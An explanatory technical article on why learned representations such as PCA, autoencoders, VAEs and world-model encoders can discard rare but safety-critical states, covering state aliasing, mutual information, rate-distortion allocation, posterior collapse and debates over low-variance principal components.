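# Keeping rare but consequential states in learned representations

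## What does it mean for a learned representation to lose a rare state?

A learned representation is a list of numbers that a machine-learning system computes from a larger input, such as a camera image, and then uses in place of that input. The list is usually much shorter than the input, so it leaves out some information. Training determines what is left out. It adjusts the system to score well on some measure averaged over a large body of data, so a detail that barely affects the average can be lost even when a serious failure depends on it. This problem occurs in robot control, molecular simulation and the interpretation of large language models.

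Suppose a wheeled robot drives through a warehouse with one camera. Each image has 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, and occasionally shows a small obstacle on the floor that covers 16 of the 4,096 pixels. A neural network, the encoder, maps the image to a vector of perhaps 200 numbers, the latent. Everything downstream receives only the latent. Some designs add a decoder, a second network that turns the latent back into an image. The training objective is the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes. With a decoder, it can be the average difference between the image and its copy, which is called a reconstruction objective. Without a decoder, a common choice is latent prediction, which trains the encoder so that the next latent can be predicted from the current one.

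A world model consists of an encoder and a model of how the encoder's latent changes under the robot's actions. The robot plans by trying out candidate actions on the latent and picking the one with the best predicted outcome. If the latent loses the obstacle, the model can predict a clear path, the planner then selects it, and the robot may react too late to stop. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this case in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of how such systems fail.

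That example is hypothetical, but Mootz, Amani and Akhavian produced something close to it in simulation in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026). A planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze that contains a block. The encoder receives the ball's position and velocity and two consecutive 64-by-64 images in which the block is visible, and its latent has 192 numbers. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block sits, so that the same push causes a collision in one scene and is safe in the other. They trained a classifier on the latent to predict collisions. It made the same prediction for both scenes in every pair, predicting a collision in 484 pairs and no collision in 116.

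### Variance, rarity, unpredictability and consequence

Explaining such a loss by calling the obstacle "a small, rare detail" conflates several properties. A low-variance feature contributes little to the total variance of the data. A rare state makes up a very small share of the training data. An unpredictable feature is one that the past does not determine. A feature is consequential if the right action depends on it.

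A little arithmetic shows how the first two get tangled. Suppose a feature shifts a fraction $f$ of the pixels by an amount $a$ (with brightness running from 0 to 1) in a fraction $p$ of the images, independently of everything else. It then adds

$$f a^2 p(1-p)$$

to the average variance per pixel. An obstacle on 16 pixels that changes their brightness by 0.4 and appears in half the images adds about 0.00016. If it appears in one image in a thousand, it adds about 250 times less. So rare features tend to be low-variance features too, unless they are large. What a collision costs appears nowhere in the formula.

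However, each of these properties can occur without the others. A status light that blinks once a second at the edge of the image has only low variance, since it is always there, perfectly regular, and no action depends on it. A lighting test that brightens every pixel by 0.8 in one image in a thousand, on a fixed schedule and with the robot parked, is rare, but it adds about four times as much variance as the obstacle that appears half the time. A large shutter that closes across the robot's route for half of every hour, on a timetable, is only consequential. It fills much of the image and is common and predictable, but the robot has to avoid driving into it.

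The standard example of pure unpredictability is the "noisy TV", a screen that changes channel at random. Nothing depends on what it shows, even if it is large and always on. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues put one in a simulated maze with an agent that earned reward for encountering things it predicted badly, which gave the agent a strong incentive to stay and watch. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) formalizes the idea by splitting the next observation into a predictable part and a noise term that no amount of data will reduce.

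Rarity makes learning difficult even when the feature is easy to see. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) distinguishes this difficulty from the better-known problem of high-dimensional data. Most driving data contain almost no information about crashes, so the amount of data needed to get a given number of useful examples rises steeply as the event gets rarer.

Low variance is a poor guide to importance inside a network as well. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to classify two features of its input, one simple and one complicated, and got both right on held-out data. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complicated one for around 5%. The network needed both equally. (This is variance in the latent and not in the data, so it bears on how people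 inspect representations more than on what training throws away.)

Keeping the properties apart also matters for the maze result. Every training episode had a block, so rarity can't be why the encoder lost the block.

### When two states share a latent

A representation loses a state when it gives that state the same latent as another state that calls for a different action. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, state the matching condition on the encoder. They say that a representation *aliases* two states if it maps both to the same latent, and they call it sufficient for the best policy if

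$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \implies \pi^*(s_1) = \pi^*(s_2),$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder and $\pi^*$ gives the best action in each state. Merging two views of the same empty aisle passes. Merging the empty aisle with the blocked one fails.

"Best" is relative to a goal, and the goal has to include the consequences of failure. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the robot needs to act safely. The condition is also weaker than it looks, because a latent that can express the best policy may still make that policy impossible to learn. *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (2019) recounts an example from McCallum's 1996 work in which merging states that share a best action can prevent an agent from learning the best policy. Rakelly and colleagues therefore add a stricter condition, under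 which merged states must agree on the value of every action, not just on which action is best.

When two states share a latent, a planner or collision detector that receives only that latent cannot distinguish them. Any such component is a function $r$ of the latent and a proposed action $u$. If the encoder $E$ gives $E(o_1) = E(o_2)$ for observations of the two states, then $r(E(o_1), u) = r(E(o_2), u)$. When the action is safe in one state and causes a collision in the other, $r$ is wrong about at least one of them, even with a bigger detector or better labels.

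Information theory has a graded version, for latents that overlap without coinciding. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ in bits and $H(Y \mid X)$ is what remains once $X$ is known. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the relevant law, the data processing inequality: for any function $t$, $I(t(X);Y) \leq I(X;Y)$. Computing on a latent cannot raise its mutual information with the presence of an obstacle.

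Mutual information is also an average, so a rare state contributes little to it. Knowing whether an obstacle is present provides 1 bit of information if obstacles appear in half the images. If they appear in one image in a thousand, an encoder that drops the obstacle entirely loses only about 0.011 bits per image. This loss does not depend on how much the obstacle matters. Howard, in a 1966 remark that *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) quotes, observed that if losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same information.

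If an earlier latent contained the obstacle, a system with memory can still avoid it after later latents lose it. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system where memory does not help at all. The state has two coordinates, and the encoder keeps only the first. The second grows exponentially on its own, does not affect the first, and makes the system less safe as it grows. If one run starts with the second coordinate at exactly zero and another starts with it slightly above zero, the first run stays safe forever and the second does not. The latent is zero throughout both runs, so no function of the whole history of latents and actions can distinguish them. If the hidden coordinate affects the visible one even weakly, its value can in principle be computed from how the latent changes. The construction proves that unrecoverable cases exist, but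 how often trained encoders produce them is an empirical question.

### Missing from the image, or missing from the latent

A second encoder that goes back to the image can recover what the first one dropped. It can't recover what the camera never captured. The maze experiment is a clean case of dropping, because Mootz and colleagues trained a separate encoder on the same inputs, using only labels of which actions were safe. A classifier on its latent told the two scenes apart in 86% of the pairs. That latent had 20 numbers against the planner's 192, so lack of room does not explain the missing block. (The smaller latent only had to support one kind of prediction, and this is one maze and one world model.)

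*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports the opposite case, in which the observations contain little information about the dangerous state. A real robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. With a colour camera and an infrared camera, the controller lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, it failed 85% of the time. Apart from some visible melting, a colour image does not show temperature, so there was little for any encoder to keep.

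To estimate how much each latent revealed about overheating, the same researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that tests whether a feature can be read from a fixed latent. The colour latent removed about 22% of the uncertainty about the safety label, and the infrared latent removed about 80%. The gap looked much smaller in plain accuracy, at 87% and 97%. On balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe moments equal weight, colour fell to 63%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Because the 22% was measured on a latent, it cannot by itself show whether the camera failed to capture the missing information or the encoder discarded it, but in this case the physics of the sensor can.

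A feature that is absent from the latent also differs from one that is present but hard to read. The linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), detects only what a linear function can pick out. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues, a successful probe is therefore good evidence that the information is present, but a failed one is poor evidence that it is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also distinguishes between information being present and being linearly decodable.

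Encryption is an extreme case of information that is present but hard to read. Xu and colleagues observe that an encrypted message contains everything the plain text does for a reader with unlimited computing power, but almost nothing for a practical one. They define "usable" information relative to the set of predictors a reader can run. Under that definition, computation can create usable information, as it does when it decrypts a message. A better downstream network might therefore recover an obstacle that the representation encodes in a hard-to-read form, but it cannot recover one that the representation leaves out.

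In practice, an encoder can lose a rare state almost completely without erasing it. In the maze, the latents of two paired scenes differed slightly, so some trace of the block remained, but the median distance between them was only about 0.00001 of the distance between unrelated collision scenes. The classifier's score changed by at most 0.00016 between the two scenes. It was not claimed to be the best possible classifier for that latent, but a difference so small would probably be lost in the world model's prediction error.

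### Why compress at all

A learned representation is meant to discard some information. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a self-driving car whose cameras record the colour of buildings and the species of roadside trees as well as traffic lights and pedestrians. Leaving the buildings and trees out of the latent lets the driving policy learn from fewer examples and transfer more easily to another city. Too much information in the latent slows learning, but too little prevents the policy from ever becoming optimal. Random noise that is independent at each moment can be dropped without harm, and Rakelly and colleagues note that even a representation sufficient for every task may discard it.

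The same operation removes both irrelevant and consequential detail. *Bad Habits* (2023), following McCallum, treats useful abstraction and harmful aliasing as two aspects of the same thing. Quellec (2026), in *Constrained latent state modeling*, warns that training a latent to ignore nuisance variation may also suppress subtle but informative signals. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) gives the examples of a traffic light and a distant pedestrian, small details that may each change what a driver should do.

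The training objective mostly determines which details a representation loses. Rakelly and colleagues demonstrated this by training encoders on random play of a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. One objective rewarded latents from which the player's last action could be inferred. Because the player doesn't control the fruit, the resulting latent recorded its position poorly. In a variant of the game, the paddle had a gripper that must be open to make the catch. When the objective related successive latents but left out the action, attempts to read the gripper's state from the latent did no better than chance. A third objective, which related the next latent to the current latent and action together, preserved both the fruit's position and the gripper's state.

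Common training objectives have different weaknesses. According to *StarWM* (2026), reconstruction ties the latent to the image but overemphasises irrelevant detail, while training without reconstruction ignores noise but can lose key information. Latent prediction also needs an anti-collapse regulariser, a penalty that stops the encoder from giving every input the same latent. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) points out that the regulariser it studies does not specify which information should survive, so a varied background can satisfy it.

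When a model is trained by reconstruction, irrelevant parts of a complex scene can dominate the objective. *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) removes the decoder for this reason. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) had already reported the problem. Its encoder, trained to reproduce game images, preserved the detailed brick pattern on the side walls in the shooter *Doom*, which made no difference to play, but failed to reproduce the road tiles in a car-racing game.

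## Why does training to reconstruct the input discard low-variance features?

Reconstruction objectives usually measure the squared error between an input and its decoded copy. Leaving out a feature raises this error, on average, by at most the variance that the feature contributes, because the decoder can always fill in the feature's mean. Principal component analysis (PCA), in which the encoder and decoder are linear, is the simplest case and has an exact solution.

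### PCA from squared error

Let $x$ be a vector of measurements with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the measurements vary together. Suppose the latent has room for one number. The encoder projects $x$ onto a direction $u$ of length 1, giving $z = u^\top(x-\mu)$, and the decoder returns $\hat{x} = \mu + zu$. The decoder restores the part of $x - \mu$ that lies along $u$ and loses the rest, so by Pythagoras the average error is

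$$\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\Sigma - u^\top \Sigma u.$$

The first term is the total variance, which depends only on the data. The second is the variance along $u$, which the latent retains. Minimizing the error is therefore the same as maximizing the retained variance.

The eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of $\Sigma$ are uncorrelated directions with variances $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$. The variance along any other direction is a weighted average of these, so the best single direction to keep is $v_1$. If the representation can keep $r$ numbers, the best choice is $v_1$ to $v_r$, and the average error is the sum of the remaining variances. *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis* (Tembine, 2026) defines PCA as minimizing this error. An autoencoder is an encoder and decoder trained together. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior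 Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1989 result by Baldi and Hornik that, if both are linear, the best solution spans the same subspace as the leading principal components.

Which features training discards depends on the units of measurement, because a length recorded in millimetres has a million times the variance of the same length in metres.

### What a rare state adds to the variance

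A rare state of frequency $p$ that shifts observations by a distance $d$ along some direction adds $p(1-p)d^2$ to the variance there, by the formula given earlier for the obstacle. With $p = 0.0001$ and $d = 10$, this is about 0.01. If ordinary readings along that direction have variance 1, the rare state is ten standard deviations from normal and easy to spot, but it only raises the variance from 1 to 1.01. If the latent has room for only one more direction, PCA will keep a direction of pure noise with variance 1.02 instead.

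The same expression gives the cost of merging the two states in any encoder, linear or not. If the rare state and the normal one share a latent, the decoder has to return one copy for both. The copy with the least average squared error is their mean, which lies $pd$ from the normal state and $(1-p)d$ from the rare one. The average error is then

$$(1-p)(pd)^2 + p\big((1-p)d\big)^2 = p(1-p)d^2.$$

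In the example, the reconstruction of a rare observation is off by almost 10 units, so its squared error is about 100. Averaging over the data divides that by 10,000, leaving about 0.01.

The warehouse robot's obstacle changes 16 pixels by 0.4, so $d^2$ is 16 × 0.4², or 2.56. If the obstacle appears in one image in a thousand, losing it adds about 0.0026 to the average squared error per image. Losing a barely visible flicker that moves all 4,096 pixels up or down together by 0.02 adds 1.64, about 640 times as much.

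### Dividing a budget of bits

PCA keeps a component exactly or drops it. Rate-distortion theory, the theory of lossy compression, also allows a component to be kept approximately. Any digital copy of a continuous signal has some error (Kipnis, Eldar and Goldsmith, 2018, *Analog-to-Digital Compression*), so compressing to a limited number of bits requires choosing how much error to accept in each component.

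For independent Gaussian components, each bit spent on a component cuts its squared error by a factor of four. A component with variance $v$ that gets $b$ bits keeps an error of $v\,2^{-2b}$. At the best allocation, an extra sliver of a bit must save the same amount in every component that receives any, since otherwise moving bits around would help. That makes the remaining error equal across those components, at a level $\theta$, and gives

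$$b = \max\!\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{v}{\theta}\right).$$

This rule is called reverse water-filling, and $\theta$ is the water level. When $v$ is below $\theta$, the logarithm is negative, so the component gets zero bits and the decoder replaces it with its mean. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) restates this classical result.

For example, when $\theta = 1$, components with variances 16, 4 and 0.5 get 2, 1 and 0 bits, leaving errors of 1, 1 and 0.5. Moving one bit from the second component to the third would raise the second's error from 1 to 4 but lower the third's only from 0.5 to 0.125. The allocation would be the same even if only the third component revealed a hazard.

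*SPECTRA* (2026) applies the rule to the key-value cache, the store of intermediate vectors that a language model keeps for text it has already processed. In one layer of the model Llama-3.1-8B, with an average budget of one bit per coordinate, the method gave no bits to the lowest-variance groups of coordinates and kept about 768 of the 1,024 coordinates.

### When a nonlinear code keeps a rare state

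The water-filling formula assumes Gaussian data, and data with a rare, large jump are far from Gaussian. Suppose ordinary readings along some direction have variance 0.5, and a rare state shifts one reading in 10,000 by 10. The total variance is only 0.51, so at $\theta = 1$ the formula allocates no bits to this direction.

Wang and Gündüz (2026), in *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling*, analyse data that come from several Gaussian groups. The best code needs at most $H(T)$ more bits per observation than a code that is given the group labels, where $H(T)$ is the entropy of the label $T$. For a one-in-10,000 state, that is about 0.0015 bits. Using those bits to signal the state to the decoder lowers the average error by about 0.01, whereas using them on the high-variance components would lower it by only about 0.002. So the best nonlinear code keeps this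 rare state, even though PCA would drop it in favour of any direction with more variance.

The same comparison gives a rough threshold. For a direction that would otherwise get no bits, signalling a rare jump pays when

$$d^2 > 2\theta\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{p}\right),$$

provided the jump is large enough to recognize. With $\theta = 1$ and $p = 0.0001$, that means a jump of more than about 4.5. Making the state a hundred times rarer raises the threshold only to about 5.4, because rarity reduces the cost of the signal almost as fast as it reduces the benefit. The signal does have a price, though. For sparse signals, *On the rate distortion function of Bernoulli Gaussian sequences* (2009) derives a lower bound with a term of $p\log_2(1/p)$ bits for small errors, which is nearly the whole cost of saying when a rare non-zero value occurs.

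Wang and Gündüz also find that when the bit budget is close to zero, the value of the first bits depends on a quantity called a sub-Gaussian proxy, which equals the variance for Gaussian data and is larger when the tails are heavy. For the jump of 10, the proxy is about 5.4 by a standard formula for two-valued variables, while the variance is 0.01.

Low variance alone therefore does not force a nonlinear encoder to drop a rare state. The encoder can keep a large jump, but it can keep a small one like the warehouse obstacle only if the water level is low. These results also describe the best possible code, which training may not find. A batch of 256 observations contains a one-in-10,000 state about 2.5% of the time, so most training steps provide no signal about it.

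### Posterior collapse

A variational autoencoder (VAE), the kind of encoder that Ha and Schmidhuber used for their game images, builds the trade-off between bits and error into its training objective. For each latent dimension its encoder outputs a mean and a variance, and the decoder receives a random sample from that distribution. Training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

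Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance that the decoder assumes in the data. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the latent's distribution for a given input, $q(z \mid x)$, is from a fixed prior $p(z)$, usually a standard normal. The weight $\beta$ is 1 in the original VAE. In posterior collapse, the divergence falls to zero for some latent dimension, which then has the same distribution for every input and carries no information about the input.

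In a linear VAE, collapse has an exact threshold. Take a direction of the data with variance $\lambda$. Let the encoder multiply it by a small number $w$ and add noise of variance 1, and let the decoder multiply the result by a small number $u$. Compared with leaving the latent unused, the objective changes to leading order by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{u^2}{\sigma^2} - \frac{2uw\lambda}{\sigma^2} + \beta\lambda w^2\right].$$

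The middle term is the gain from better reconstruction. The first is the damage from latent noise leaking into the copy, and the last is the KL penalty. If

$$\lambda \leq \beta\sigma^2,$$

no choice of $u$ and $w$ makes the sum negative, so using the latent does not pay. Wang and Ziyin (2022) prove this threshold in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*. They also show that this local test is enough for complete collapse: whenever small changes cannot improve on the fully collapsed solution, no other solution is better. Lucas and colleagues had found the case $\beta = 1$, by showing that a linear VAE has the same optimum as a probabilistic version of PCA.

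Above the threshold, a latent dimension carries $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(\lambda/\beta\sigma^2)$ bits, which matches the water-filling formula with $\beta\sigma^2$ as the water level. Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023) derived this match for a linear VAE with unlimited data in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, using a method from statistical physics that is reliable in practice but not rigorous. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the results for the three components from the earlier example are as follows.

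| Variance of the component | Bits at β = 0.25 | Bits at β = 1 | Bits at β = 4 | Bits at β = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ichikawa and Hukushima also found that once $\beta$ reaches the variance of the strongest direction, the latent collapses no matter how large the dataset is. More data of the same kind would not help a linear VAE keep a rare state either, because $p$, and therefore the variance, would stay the same.

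How far does this carry over to nonlinear networks? Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They counted a dimension as collapsed if its divergence from the prior stayed below 0.01 for at least 99% of the images. With $\sigma^2$ fixed at 10, 89.88% of the dimensions collapsed. At 1, a common default, the share was 27.38%, at 0.1 it was 3.25%, and at 0.01 it was zero. That is the direction the linear theory predicts. On a dataset of celebrity faces the pattern was less tidy: 2.52% of dimensions collapsed at $\sigma^2 = 1$ but 32.72% at 0.1. (These figures count latent dimensions. A nonlinear encoder can put several features into one dimension, so they do not say how many features were lost.)

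Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, extend the threshold for complete collapse to nonlinear VAEs, arguing that every latent dimension collapses when $\sigma^2$ exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. On eight-dimensional Gaussian data whose largest eigenvalue was 1, their nonlinear VAE collapsed at $\sigma^2 = 1$, as predicted. But their criterion only tests whether the collapsed solution is stable against small changes, so it could miss a better solution further away. The mixture calculation suggests that such a solution might exist for data with rare, large jumps.

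Lowering $\sigma^2$ or $\beta$ keeps more low-variance features but can worsen the model's fit to the data. In the MNIST experiment, the model with $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ had no collapsed dimensions but fitted the images much worse than the model with $\sigma^2 = 1$, even after the researchers re-tuned the noise level. Lucas and colleagues recommend learning $\sigma^2$ during training, but in their own runs between 23% and 74% of the dimensions still collapsed, depending on the starting value. Wang and Ziyin prove that even in the linear case, a learned $\sigma^2$ does not prevent collapse for every dataset. A linear VAE that avoids collapse still has a limited number of latent dimensions, which it fills in order of variance.

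According to *λ-VAE* (2026), existing remedies tend to act on the training objective as a whole. This makes them imprecise for preserving a rare hazard, because a lower threshold also admits every other feature of similar variance, including noise. Wang and Ziyin point out that partial collapse may even be desirable because removing weak directions can denoise the data, which is a reasonable defence if weak directions are mostly noise.

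### An example with two sensors

A hypothetical machine has two independent, normally distributed sensor readings, both with mean zero. The first has variance 1,000,000 and the second has variance 1. The machine fails when the second reading exceeds 3, which happens with probability 0.00135.

PCA with one component keeps only the first reading, which accounts for 99.9999% of the variance. Because the readings are independent, that component contains no information about failure.

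A detector that sees only this component can be right 99.865% of the time by always reporting "safe". But suppose a missed failure has a loss of 10,000 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. Always reporting "safe" then has an average loss of 13.5 per observation, while always raising the alarm has an average loss of 0.99865. Always raising the alarm is the best policy for a detector that can't read the second sensor whenever a miss is more than about 740 times as bad as a false alarm. A detector that could read the second sensor would have zero loss.

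A flag for whether the second reading exceeds 3 needs only about 0.015 bits per observation, while water-filling at $\theta = 1$ allocates about 10 bits to the first reading. But the flag would lower the average squared error by about 0.015, and using those bits for the first reading instead would lower it by about 0.02. So in this example, even the best nonlinear code drops the hazard at that water level.

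Rescaling both readings to variance 1 would remove PCA's bias toward the first. This is easy with two labelled sensors. In an image, however, the hazard rarely has its own coordinate, and rescaling every low-variance direction amplifies the noise along with the hazard.

### Tembine's erasure theorems

Tembine generalizes this kind of example. Write the data as

$$X = \mu + \sum_j z_j v_j,$$

where the $v_j$ are the principal directions, and assume that the coordinates $z_j$ are mutually independent. PCA keeps the first $r$ coordinates. Assume also that the label $Y$, such as "safe" or "failing", is a function of the discarded coordinates alone. The first theorem, information erasure, states that

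$$I(Y; P_rX) = 0,$$

where $P_rX$ is the PCA output. Seeing that output never changes the probability of any label.

The second theorem, Bayes collapse, concerns costs. Let $C_{ab}$ be the cost of choosing $a$ when the truth is $b$, and let $\pi_b$ be the overall frequency of $b$. Then for any classifier $f$ on the PCA output,

$$\inf_f \mathbb{E}\big[C_{f(P_rX),Y}\big] = \min_a \sum_b C_{ab}\,\pi_b.$$

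The right-hand side is the cost of the best constant action. For the two sensors it is the smaller of 13.5 and 0.99865.

Both theorems are correct, but their conclusions follow almost directly from their assumptions. They assume that the label depends only on the discarded coordinates and that these are independent of the kept ones, so the kept ones carry no information about the label. The proof never uses the size of the variances. It would apply equally to a method that kept the lowest-variance coordinates and discarded the highest-variance ones, as long as the label depended only on what was discarded. PCA guarantees only that the coordinates are uncorrelated, which is weaker than independence except in special cases such as jointly Gaussian data. Tembine calls the setup the "absolute worst-case configuration". The theorems prove that PCA can erase a hazard completely while keeping almost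 all the variance, but they do not show that this is common.

A rare state can still be identified after its low-variance coordinate is discarded if the remaining coordinates depend on that one, as they do in the paper's own worked examples. In one, the data take the values (10, 0) and (−10, 0) with probability 0.49 each, and a rare state at (0, 1) has probability 0.02. PCA keeps the first coordinate, which has variance 98, and discards the second, which has variance 0.0196. A rule that flags any point whose first coordinate is near zero still identifies the rare state every time. Tembine wrongly concludes that the best classifier must always predict the common class, on the grounds that no single threshold on the first coordinate isolates the rare state.

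The other example has a rare class that makes up 1% of the data. PCA keeps a coordinate on which both classes have mean zero, but the common class has variance 100 and the rare class has variance 1. Tembine describes the rare class as completely unresolvable on this coordinate, but a reading close to zero raises its probability from 1% to about 9%. With the paper's costs of 100 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, raising the alarm only for readings within about 2.2 of zero costs roughly 0.20 per observation, against 0.99 for the best policy that ignores the reading.

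Tembine's simulation satisfies the assumptions by construction. It has 20 independent coordinates, of which PCA keeps five, and a label that is positive when the sum of the other 15 is in its top 1%. PCA retained 95.2% of the variance, but a classifier using its output had an area under the ROC curve of 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing. Other numbers from the experiment give reason for caution. The reported information about the label in a cost-weighted variant of PCA is 0.89 nats, but a label that is positive 1% of the time contains only about 0.056 nats.

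Results on real data are less extreme. Tembine reports that a linear classifier scored 0.62 on the PCA output for 284,807 credit card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. That score is probably too low to be useful for catching fraud, but it is above chance, so PCA kept some information about the rare class.

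## Are low-variance features usually signal or noise?

A bias toward high-variance directions does little harm if the low-variance ones mostly contain noise. Statisticians have argued about whether they do since at least the 1950s, mainly in work on principal component regression. This method predicts a response, such as the date a monsoon arrives, from the principal components of the measurements instead of the measurements themselves. By the late 1970s, several authors had recommended keeping only the components with the most variance. Mosteller and Tukey defended the practice in a 1977 textbook by arguing that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean". Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, called this view a misconception, citing Hotelling's 1957 warning that even the last component can matter.

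### Why leading components tend to predict better

PCA ignores the response, so it isn't obvious why its leading components should predict the response well. In practice they often do, and Artemiou and Li (2009), in *On Principal Components and Regression*, offered a probabilistic explanation. Suppose the response is linear in the measurements,

$$Y = \beta^\top X + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise. Artemiou and Li treat the covariance matrix of $X$ as random, with any variance equally likely to go with any direction, and they assume that $\beta$ is random and independent of it. Jones and Artemiou (2020), in *On principal components regression with hilbertian predictors*, state the resulting theorem: of any two components, the one with more variance has a better than even chance of correlating more strongly with the response.

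To see why, write $\beta_i$ for the part of $\beta$ that lies along the principal direction $v_i$. The squared correlation between the response and component $i$ is

$$\rho_i^2 = \frac{\lambda_i\,\beta_i^2}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

If $\beta$ has no preferred direction, a step of a given size affects the response about equally in every direction, on average. But the data take bigger steps along high-variance directions, so those directions account for more of the response. Ni (2011), in *Principal Component Regression Revisited*, worked out the exact probability when $\beta$ is equally likely to point any way:

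$$P(\rho_i^2 \geq \rho_j^2) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_j}}.$$

If the response depends linearly on the components, with coefficients that point in a random direction, a component with 4 times the variance of another correlates more strongly with the response 70% of the time. With 100 times the variance, it does so 94% of the time, and with 10,000 times, 99.4%. Hall and Yang reached a related conclusion in 2010 without assuming a random direction. According to Jones and Artemiou, they found that keeping the highest-variance components minimizes the worst-case error in a linear model when nothing is known about how the response relates to the components.

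This is a real argument for the default, but it depends heavily on $\beta$ being independent of the variances. Jones and Artemiou also considered coefficients whose typical size differs between directions, in which case the better-than-even guarantee can fail. If the coefficients along the low-variance direction are typically $c$ times as large, the square root in Ni's formula is divided by $c$. With a variance ratio of 100, the low-variance component is more likely to be the better predictor once $c$ exceeds 10.

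Hazards may often violate the independence assumption. For example, operators hold the temperature of a chemical reactor within a narrow band because deviations are dangerous. The temperature therefore has low variance, and for the same reason it has a high coefficient in any model of what causes accidents.

### Jolliffe's counterexamples

Jolliffe gave four examples in which low-variance components predict the response.

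| Response | Important components | Share of variance of the smallest one |
|---|---|---|
| A chemical engineering outcome, from 9 variables | 1st, 3rd, 4th, 6th, 7th and 8th | 0.06% |
| Date of monsoon onset, from 10 variables | 8th, 2nd and 10th, in order of importance | under 1% |
| An economic outcome, from 6 variables | 4th and 5th among those needed | 0.04% |
| Height of the cloud base at Cardiff Airport | the last | 0.4% |

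Cloud-base height depends on humidity, which is related to the difference between the air temperature and the dewpoint (the temperature at which the air would be saturated). The two temperatures rise and fall together, so their difference varies little. If two measurements have equal variance and correlation $r$, their sum accounts for $(1+r)/2$ of the total variance and their difference for $(1-r)/2$, which is 0.5% when $r = 0.99$. In the Cardiff data from 1966 to 1973, the last component was approximately this difference and was easily the best predictor.

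The same thing can happen when a response depends on a small difference between two large, correlated quantities. Two trucks in a convoy each travel hundreds of kilometres while the gap between them varies by a few metres. PCA on their positions would rank the gap last, even though the gap determines whether they collide.

Jolliffe concluded that such cases "may be rather common in practice", but four chosen examples can't establish how common. The best-known examples before 1982 seemed not to need the low-variance components. Kendall's needed only the first 3 of 5 components and Jeffers's the first 6 of 13, although a later analysis of Jeffers's data also found a role for the 7th, 8th and 12th. The three published regressions in the table had at most ten variables, presumably chosen because they seemed relevant. An image has thousands of pixels that nobody chose for relevance, so its low-variance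 components could plausibly be much noisier.

### Image classifiers that use the low-variance directions

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested this on TinyImagenet, a dataset of small photographs. They projected every training and test image onto different subsets of the dataset's principal components, then trained the same kind of classifier from scratch on each filtered version. The classifier reached 45% accuracy with the top components, which explained 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom components, which explained 20%.

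This is strong evidence against treating the trailing components of photographs as noise, but it does not show that the leading ones are useless. The two subsets overlap, since 90% and 20% add up to more than 100%. The variance of natural images also falls very quickly from one component to the next, so the bottom subset probably contained far more components than the top one. The test compared a few broad patterns of light and dark with a very large number of fine details, so it provides little evidence about any single low-variance direction.

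The mismatch between reconstruction and classification also depended on the dataset. On images without a background, the directions that were best for reconstruction also worked well for classification, even with a latent only 20% as large as the input. Backgrounds, higher resolution and more classes all made the mismatch worse.

In a second experiment, autoencoders learned the high-variance directions first and the low-variance ones, which were more useful for classification, much later. The reason is easiest to see when gradient descent trains a single linear map to copy its input. Each step shrinks the error along a direction by a fraction proportional to the variance there, so a direction with a thousandth of the variance takes about a thousand times as many steps. Balestriero and LeCun use this delay to explain why masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image,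 keep improving as classifiers after 1,600 passes through the data.

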